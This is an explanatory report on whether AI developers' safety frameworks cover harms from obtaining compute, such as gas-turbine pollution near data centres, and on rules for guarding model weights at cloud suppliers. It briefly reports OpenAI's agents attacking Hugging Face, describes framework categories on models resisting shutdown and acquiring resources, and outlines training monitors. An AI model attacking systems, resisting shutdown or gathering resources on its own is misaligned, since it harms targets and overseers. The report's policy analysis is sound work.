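# Do AI developers' safety commitments cover the harms of obtaining computing power?

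## What are safety frameworks, and how do developers obtain computing power?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The developer uses it to name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving competent help with building a biological weapon, and to promise particular precautions if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have one.

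The same companies need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train a model and run it for users. A developer's choices about where, from whom and on what terms it gets compute (its compute procurement) affect people who may never use the product. Gas turbines beside a data centre pollute neighbours' air, and a large new load on a grid can raise other customers' electricity bills. Whether a safety framework covers those choices depends on how the frameworks work and how developers obtain compute.

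### How the frameworks work

The idea came from METR, a research organisation, known in 2023 as ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted it first, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as making conditional, or if-then, commitments.

Most companies' frameworks follow similar steps, though not all include every step. The developer describes a threat model, a plausible way its AI model could lead to a catastrophe, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that becomes possible. Each company defines the harms in its own words, but the threat models usually involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then tests its models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer has to restrict dangerous uses and tighten security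 around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. If it cannot do that in time, it withholds the model or stops developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks then in existence and conditions for halting development in eight.

Thresholds can be quite exact. Anthropic (2023) organized its thresholds into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Abilities that further training could unlock for less than 1% of the total training cost also counted. Anthropic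 promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its precautions. That first policy mentions compute in a footnote, as a way to make models more capable. The footnote defines "scaling" as doing this through more training compute or better algorithms.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, a model that meets the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met that threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its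 own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring carried a compute overhead of about 20%, so a safeguard can itself add to the demand for compute.

Developers have found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot confidently claim that the risk is low, but it also found the results of slower laboratory trials ambiguous. Partly for that reason, Anthropic restructured the RSP in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the company's models every three to six months. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP,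 from 1.0 to 3.4. With revisions this frequent, a developer could easily add compute procurement to its framework or remove an existing promise.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. The companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The remaining promises concern internal accountability, transparency, and the role of governments,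 academics and the public in assessing the risks.

A company could leave procurement out of its framework without breaking these commitments, which do not mention electricity, data centres, chips or suppliers. The first commitment could be stretched to cover a power plant, because it has companies assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" and consider the context in which they develop a model as well as the one in which they deploy it. In environmental accounting, a product's lifecycle begins at the mine. But this reading is strained, because the risks in question are those that the models or systems pose, and the examples of mitigations are changes to a system's behaviour and security controls on unreleased weights.

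Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and noted that IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the results ranged from 8% to about 35%. Five large developers have since published or updated fuller versions, as legal deadlines in the US and EU drew near. The Future of Life Institute argues in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that those frameworks still have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides. Frameworks are also no longer wholly voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large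 developers to write, publish and follow one.

### From the mine to the power plant

Mining companies dig up copper, quartz and scarcer minerals for computing hardware, and refiners purify them. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips that data centres use for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Other firms mount the chips in servers and ship the servers to data centres, which are large buildings full of cooling and electrical equipment. Power plants supply the electricity, and may be anywhere on the grid or just outside the building.

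Large AI data centers can use as much electricity as cities. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips, or more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. An American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average over a year, so 200 megawatts would supply about 170,000 homes. The largest planned sites will need gigawatts. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear plant and would supply more than 800,000 homes.

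Few grids have that much capacity to spare. New data centres in the United States typically wait one to three years for a connection, and in Northern Virginia the wait can reach seven. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre over a twelve-year life. Opening a year late takes $543 million off a value of about $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity takes off $441 million. Delay does more damage because chips and other computing equipment account for most of the capital cost, whereas electricity costs less than a tenth of annual revenue. This ranking explains much of what developers do. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary, and they trust the ranking more than any single figure.

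Some developers use on-site gas power, from turbines or engines that supply a data centre directly instead of through the grid, because it can bring the opening forward by a year or more. It costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most markets, and the equipment is scarce (GE Vernova, a large turbine maker, has sold out through 2028). Most operators see it as a temporary source until they can connect to the grid. Gas turbines also emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and fine particles. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss that pollution as damage to health and as a political risk for projects. They reasonably leave it out of the costs in their model, which estimates a company's returns, because the company does not pay for its neighbours' illnesses.

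Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a developer pays a supplier for computing, the supplier burns gas to provide it, and a woman living half a mile away breathes the exhaust. She is a third party to the deal, and her worse air is the externality. (Externalities can also be good, as when a new power line for the data centre makes her own supply more reliable.) The exhaust is an upstream harm, because it comes from what has to happen before the model can run. If a criminal later uses the model to break into her bank account, that harm is downstream, because it comes from the model's use. Capability thresholds can catch downstream harms, but they rely on tests of what a model can do, which give no information about the turbines that power it.

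### Who picks the power source

A developer's influence over the turbines depends on how it gets its computing power. There are four main ways, and many arrangements combine them. In the United States, whoever owns or operates the polluting equipment is generally responsible for getting an air permit, regardless of who uses the electricity.

A developer that owns its site chooses the land, and with it the local grid, and decides whether to wait for a grid connection or bring in generators. Meta's planned sites include 400 megawatts of on-site generation in Ohio, and Colossus, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, uses roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines. The developer or a subsidiary is normally responsible for the permits, but an owner may hire a power company that owns and runs the turbines and holds the air permit for them.

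A developer can also have a site built to order. At Abilene, Crusoe, an infrastructure company, put up the buildings, Oracle provides the cloud service, and OpenAI uses the computing. Some of the initial phase relies on gas turbines. In this arrangement, the builder or the power supplier usually applies for the permits and proposes the power source. The customer still has a great deal of influence because it can set terms before construction begins, including how much power it needs, by what date, and, if it chooses, from what kind of plant. An early enough deadline may lead to the use of gas even if the contract doesn't specify it.

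Developers have the least control when they buy cloud capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing from data centres that serve many customers at once. The cloud company chose how to power those buildings, often years earlier, and the permits are in its name or its landlord's. An ordinary customer can choose little beyond the region. A very large customer may get something closer to a built-to-order site than a shared one, even if it is billed as cloud capacity. One example is Amazon's cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as an Amazon-Anthropic project.

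The fourth way is to rent a whole existing site, as Anthropic did with Colossus in 2026. The landlord has already chosen the power source and should hold the permits. But the tenant knows exactly which site it is renting, can inspect the generators and paperwork before signing, and can make cleaner power a condition of the lease. All of this is harder for a cloud customer whose work moves between a dozen buildings.

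When the power comes from the grid, the utility and the grid operator decide which plants run, not the parties to these deals, though a buyer can pay for new wind or solar generation to match its use. An outsider can often look up who holds a permit but can rarely find out what the customer asked for, because contracts for compute are seldom public.

### Three kinds of supply-chain concern

When an AI company talks about the security of its supply chain, it may have any of three things in mind.

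One risk is theft or tampering. A spy might copy a model's weights from a rented data centre, or someone might alter a chip on its way there. Safety frameworks deal with this at length, and the Seoul signatories promised to invest in protection against hackers and disloyal employees.

Another is interruption to supply. In North America, large electrical transformers now take more than two years on average to arrive, and can take up to five. War in the Middle East has disrupted the Emirati ports through which building materials reach data centres in the Gulf. A company that depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan has reason to worry about disruption there.

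This report concerns harm to outsiders, which developers have less incentive to prevent than harm to themselves. Theft and interruption cost a developer money, so it would guard against them even without a published promise. Air pollution costs it nothing unless a law, a contract or public anger makes it pay. Solving one problem can also worsen another. For example, on-site gas turbines spare a data centre a seven-year queue for a grid connection, but expose its neighbours to exhaust.

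## Which harms do safety frameworks cover?

None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 lists pollution or any other environmental damage among its risk areas. A power plant's exhaust may do too little damage to count as a catastrophe, or the frameworks may not cover that kind of damage at any scale. The difference matters because AI's demand for electricity is growing, and enough new data centres would eventually bring their exhaust within the frameworks only if the amount of damage is the sole obstacle.

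### What the developers set out to prevent

Anthropic sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk. A footnote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, defines the term as the risk of "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI". Its examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic specifies no number of deaths or dollar amount and says it uses the term in its plain sense. Some laws do set numerical thresholds, and Anthropic addresses those laws in separate compliance documents.

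The policy has four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the few experts who could design new kinds. Anthropic has in mind weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

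That last threshold does mention energy, but as a field of research, alongside robotics and weapons development, in which very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The framework mentions compute as an ingredient of AI progress and, in the change log, as a measure used in testing models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower and more exact threshold, defining severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on that scale: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists Research Categories, which are abilities that concern it but do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking. One of these is a model's ability to survive on its own, resist shutdown, acquire resources to expand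 its operations, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. Those resources would presumably include computing power. The framework has no category for how OpenAI itself obtains computing power.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU requirements. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm "from the development, storage, use, or deployment" of the company's most advanced models. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI currently applies this definition to cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

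METR quotes the key passages from the other large developers' frameworks. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities needed to cause it. Microsoft rates each ability it tracks as low, medium, high or critical. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if, for example, it makes developing and using a known weapon much easier for someone with little skill. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

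| Framework | Stated focus | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms from advanced AI | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident | Cyberattacks; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
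| Google DeepMind | Abilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Abilities that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Tracked abilities, rated from low to critical | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | Abilities that could cause severe public safety risks | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
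| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control, with numerical thresholds | CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

The last five rows date from December 2025. Large developers revised their frameworks in 2026, so some of those entries may be out of date.

Two companies outside the table cover a wider range of harms. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Nvidia also includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Neither company requires a death toll in the thousands, so developers can evidently choose to cover harms well short of catastrophe. But like the frameworks in the table, theirs cover only harms from what a model produces or what a person does with it.

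Severity alone doesn't guarantee that a framework covers a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have removed or demoted some risks that could kill a great many people. METR listed nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations among the risk areas in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. The thresholds in version 3.4 include none of them, although Anthropic treats its list as a minimum and could still assess them in a Risk Report. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the list it tracks closely to its research list.

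### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI explains how it chooses. According to the Preparedness Framework, it tracks an ability closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it drew up partly with Meta's framework in mind:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm "in the capability area, enabled by frontier AI".
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
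- **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome using the tools of about 2021. A new scale, a new kind of attacker or a much lower cost is enough to make an outcome count as new.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm as soon as it occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

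The criteria fit biological weapons well. Suppose a novice uses a model to make and release a known virus. The model's advice is the causal pathway, and OpenAI can test for it by asking the model to help with each stage, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. The virus could kill thousands of people. The novice could not have made it with a 2021 search engine, and the release cannot be reversed.

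They suit nuclear weapons less well. OpenAI says that much of the expertise for building one is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting, so it cannot easily test how much a model helps. Although a nuclear bomb would clearly cause severe harm, OpenAI keeps the risk on its research list.

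OpenAI similarly plans its safeguards around a malicious user who gets a model to help cause harm and a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. It describes these as two of the main ways a risk can arise, which allows for others, but it does not describe one in which the developer causes harm by buying something.

### Putting a power plant through the criteria

Take a data centre with several hundred megawatts of on-site gas turbines. For years, people downwind breathe extra NOx and fine particles.

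The harm from one such site would almost certainly fall short of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit and does not require a single event, so someone could add up the harm from every site over every year. Carbon dioxide emissions more plausibly meet the definition because they contribute to climate change, which is easily harmful enough, although any one developer's share is small.

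The other criteria are harder to meet. OpenAI is looking for a plausible pathway to harm that runs through an ability of the model. Doctors understand well enough how exhaust damages lungs, but that pathway doesn't depend on what the model can do. The amount of exhaust depends on how much electricity the chips draw and on what the supplier burns to make it. A failed training run that produced a model with no abilities would pollute as much as a successful run of the same size.

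Turbine exhaust does not meet the measurability criterion, because the criterion requires measurements that come from testing the model. Exhaust is otherwise one of the most measurable harms in the field. An engineer can measure NOx with a sensor in the turbine's stack, which is much easier than working out whether a chatbot would help a terrorist.

The harm is also not net new. Power companies were burning gas in large turbines long before 2021. OpenAI counts a new scale or a lower cost as new, but anyone with enough money could have put as many turbines beside a data centre, just as quickly, in 2021. Nobody did, because customers were not yet willing to pay for it.

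Finally, the damage from NOx and particles mostly builds up slowly, and the owner can reduce it by fitting pollution controls or shutting the turbines down. The early deaths it causes are irreversible, but OpenAI's criterion is about whether anyone can prevent harm on the severe scale, and the owner can. Carbon dioxide again comes closer to meeting the criterion, because much of it stays in the air for centuries.

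Exhaust from one site therefore does too little harm to be covered, and it is also excluded for several other reasons. Comparing two hypothetical explosions at the same plant separates size from those other reasons. In the first, a gas leak causes an explosion that kills 3,000 people, which is far-fetched but makes the harm large enough. In the second, someone with little skill uses an AI model to break into the plant's control system and causes the same explosion.

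| Criterion | Exhaust from one site | Accidental explosion that kills thousands | Same explosion, caused by a hacker using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible pathway through a model's abilities | No | No | Yes |
| Measurable by testing a model | No | No | Yes |
| Severe | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | No | No | Yes, if the hacker needed the model |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |

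Making the harm bigger and faster changes two of the answers but not the other three. Those three change only when a hacker uses a model to cause the harm, even though the victims, the plant and the death toll are the same in both cases. OpenAI's criteria therefore exclude pollution of any size because of how it is caused.

The framework's timing also suggests that it does not cover the harms of obtaining computing power. OpenAI applies the framework to a new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold. Leasing a gas-powered site is not a deployment, and a developer may sign the lease long before anyone trains the model that will run there.

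The passages that METR quotes from other companies' frameworks also mostly leave out the harms of obtaining computing power. Google DeepMind looks for the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm, but the harm from turbine exhaust does not depend on a model's capabilities. Meta considers whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and gas turbines can run without AI. Amazon and Microsoft also define their thresholds by what a model can do. xAI's two headings, malicious use and loss of control, do not cover a company deliberately buying electricity for ordinary commercial reasons.

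### Two readings that might let pollution in

Anthropic's definition is looser than OpenAI's criteria, and a critic could argue that it covers the harms of obtaining computing power. The footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy refers to severe harms "from advanced AI" and to the destabilization of global systems, without mentioning capabilities, and the climate is a global system. Anthropic also promises that its Risk Reports will cover the risks of its "models and actions", which include renting a data centre. Each report must give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and may add any other relevant consideration.

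On this reading, Anthropic could include its carbon emissions without changing the policy's wording. But emissions would fit poorly, because every threshold in the policy depends on what AI systems can do or how people use them. The precautions that Anthropic must describe fall under security, deployment safeguards and alignment (making models behave as intended), and cleaner electricity belongs to none of these categories. Even if the policy could cover carbon emissions, it would not cover the local air pollution affecting people who live next to the turbines, because that harm is too small to threaten to destabilize a global system.

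OpenAI's second framework could also be read to cover these harms, because it covers severe harm from the "development" of a model, and running turbines to train a model is arguably part of developing it. The threshold of 50 deaths is also low enough that someone might try to show that a large plant would cross it over a decade or so.

Ten years of turbine exhaust would probably not meet the rest of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's numerical example is a single incident to which "a model" materially contributes, and ten years of exhaust is hardly a single incident. OpenAI says its definition "includes" such cases, so others might also count, but all four of the risk areas it currently assesses concern what a model does or enables. Even a model that arranged an illegal power supply by itself might not count as out of control, because OpenAI's description of loss of control includes autonomous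 conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Running turbines without a permit is normally none of these.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI may change its criteria as it revises its Preparedness Framework following the attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that it better reflects future models and "the environments in which they operate". Axios described the revision more strongly, as a rewrite, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

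Those environments are computer systems. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and tighter limits on what those programs can reach over the internet. Automated monitors inspect a model's internal activity during training and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that investigate it. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

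These changes extend OpenAI's precautions to an earlier stage, because the company now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The precautions still cover only the model's conduct, and nothing in the announcement concerns where the electricity comes from.

OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it classed Astra as Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards,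 operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

OpenAI applies the comparison with a nuclear operator's safety case only to the model. The comparison could in principle extend to a data centre's turbines, because a nuclear safety case covers what the plant might do to its neighbours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a "model lifecycle" that begins with research and continues through internal and external deployment. If the Seoul signatories meant "lifecycle" in this sense, their promise does not cover power plants.

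### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "not designed to be comprehensive". It says that it wants to concentrate on its central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that expanding the policy to cover every obligation would work against that. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety work deals with many harms below the bar.

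There is a good practical case for leaving turbine pollution out of safety frameworks. A framework's main sanction is to withhold a model or stop developing it, which is poorly suited to pollution. The obvious remedies are pollution controls, a grid connection or another site, and withholding a finished model would not undo the pollution from its training. The work also requires different expertise, since an expert on viruses has no particular reason to understand air permits. Governments have regulated air pollution for decades, whereas little comparable existed for dangerous model abilities when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023. If a framework had to cover everything a large company might do wrong, the staff responsible for it could easily spend their time on the wrong things.

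This is a convincing argument for dealing with pollution elsewhere, but only if the company actually does so.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a useful precedent. The first version of its Preparedness Framework had a threshold for models that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, which forbid political manipulation, its usage rules, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

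The blogger thezvi rejects the argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepting that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denying that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". The post also cites output from OpenAI's own o3 model that described the company's reasoning as strategically unconvincing, which is rather weak evidence. The main objection holds up without it and also applies to power plants, because the existence of environmental regulators does not settle what a developer ought to do itself.

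OpenAI has since brought persuasion back by making harmful manipulation one of the four risk areas in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with the law in mind. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So a developer can drop a risk from the framework it designs for itself and still have to address it in the one it writes for regulators.

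Anthropic has not handed pollution over in this way. It says that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, but it does not say that either covers compute procurement, and neither looks like a natural place for it. The Responsible Scaling Policy describes the Usage Policy as rules against misusing a model, which Anthropic enforces by monitoring for violations, so those rules bind the company's users. Research on societal impacts might one day measure a data centre's effects on the surrounding town, but it does not oblige anyone to choose a cleaner supplier. Anthropic also promises separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy. That promise would cover a power plant only where the law already places a duty on Anthropic, and air-permit rules usually do not when a supplier owns and runs the turbines.

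## What do safety frameworks ask of compute suppliers?

Safety frameworks leave out a supplier's pollution, but some cover what happens inside its data centres. A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it, so if another company owns those machines, its technicians can get physical access to them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore have a safety reason to care how a supplier runs its data centres.

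### Guarding weights on someone else's machines

The strictest standards spelled out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), applied above all to models that could help a novice make weapons. One standard dealt with misuse and another with theft. Both required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". Anthropic could rent a data centre with weaker security than its own if it showed how it would make up the difference.

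Anthropic also had to review the security of its vendors and suppliers regularly, and to make sure it used only trusted code and hardware. One of the expected measures was "hardware procurement", which referred to employees' computers rather than chips in the plans Anthropic published in 2024. The computers were to come straight from vetted manufacturers, so that nobody could tamper with them on the way.

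If Anthropic could not meet the security standard, even with temporary substitutes, the rules required it to delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. On paper, poor security at a rented data centre could therefore have stopped Anthropic from training its next model.

Under the standard, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against model theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and states engaged in untargeted hacking. It excluded state programmes that targeted the company specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had access to systems that process model weights or could request it for a limited time. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic had excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.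 It called the change minor, reasoning that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick a public model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal a model. It also thought that few employees were capable of the theft.

### Is a cloud provider's technician an insider?

The footnote did not say whether a supplier's staff could count as insiders, which led to a public dispute in November 2025. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude, Anthropic's model, from many ordinary data centres, so copies of its weights had to be in those buildings. An executive at one of the three companies could have an espionage team falsify the access logs, open up a machine and extract the weights from its memory. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka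 saw no exemption for its own suppliers' teams.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, considered theft by a supplier's executives outside the policy because he counted people with such access as sophisticated insiders. He cited a US government definition of insider threats in support, and said that with models at this level he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups.

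Habryka thought that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" this way. He estimated that it would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote referred to access to the systems that process weights, which a technician can have without permission to touch the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the footnote was worded differently. Under his narrower definition, a technician without authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic's promise to guard against corporate espionage would seem to apply again.

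Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the footnote explains the phrase "internal employees" and the policy dealt with vendors and partners under separate headings. But he did not show that the weights were poorly protected. He could not inspect the actual controls, so he inferred this from the number of data centres and from an Anthropic paper recommending protections that he believed were not yet standard. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, though he did not think the arrangement was especially reckless.

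Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, found the scenario absurd because the theft would probably be a felony and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka estimated a 6% or so chance that any of the three companies would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. In Habryka's hypothetical example, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude makes that ten percentage points more likely, so the theft is worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% risk of getting caught, the theft would be worthwhile unless discovery wiped out more than 30% of the company's value. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out prison, which would matter more to the executive giving the order than to the shareholders.

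### What replaced the rules

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He also said he had come to doubt whether so much detail belonged in the policy, and Anthropic's rewrite three months later moved toward less detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no rule about third-party environments and does not define an insider. Anthropic says instead that it will keep protections at least as robust as its ASL-3 measures and publish updates in its Risk Reports. The first Risk Report, published in February 2026, has sections on Anthropic's protection levels and the security of its weights. Anthropic has promised to track and report noteworthy departures from the practices a Risk Report describes. It can therefore relax what it asks of a supplier without amending the policy.

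Anthropic now presents the more demanding standards as recommendations to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone. One is that, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic mentions employees and contractors, including the chief executive, but not a compute supplier's staff. It adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies that worried Habryka, all develop AI themselves, so such a regime could one day exempt them from being treated as threats.

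Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its goals for security and other safety work, has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave the public unable to tell what Anthropic requires of a particular data centre. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust has not asked for one.

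Under other developers' frameworks too, suppliers matter mainly because someone could steal a dangerous model from them. How much they matter depends on who owns the data centre. Google runs its models largely in its own data centres, and xAI built Colossus for itself, so most people near the machines work for the developer or its contractors. OpenAI has the same problem as Anthropic wherever it relies on a company such as Oracle. The Seoul signatories all promised to guard unreleased weights against insiders, but each can decide whether a cloud provider's technicians count as insiders.

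A developer can also make demands of outside companies without putting them in its framework. In August 2026, after security incidents in other organisations' systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out practices for partners that test certain unreleased models. Anthropic's policy would not prevent it from sending a data-centre landlord a similar list of practices for turbines.

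### Does a compute lease count as a "major contract"?

Anthropic's policy has one provision that might cover compute procurement directly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". Version 2.2 used "i.e." instead of "e.g.", which limited the duty to deployment partnerships. Anthropic changed the wording in version 3.0, so that deployment partnerships are only an example.

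On a narrow reading, the example still shows what kind of contract Anthropic has in mind. A deployment partnership lets another company offer Claude to its own customers, so it affects the policy's main concerns, which are who can use the model and with what safeguards. A lease is about price, floor space and power. In its change log, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite but does not mention a wider duty to review contracts, and the change to the Latin may only be a correction.

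On the broad reading, "major contracts" includes deals for computing. A deal for several gigawatts is certainly major, and an example does not normally limit the phrase it illustrates. The policy also addresses theft, and renting machines to run Claude means putting its weights on them. Amazon both supplies Anthropic with computing and sells access to Claude. If a single contract covers both, the officer would have to review it even on the narrow reading.

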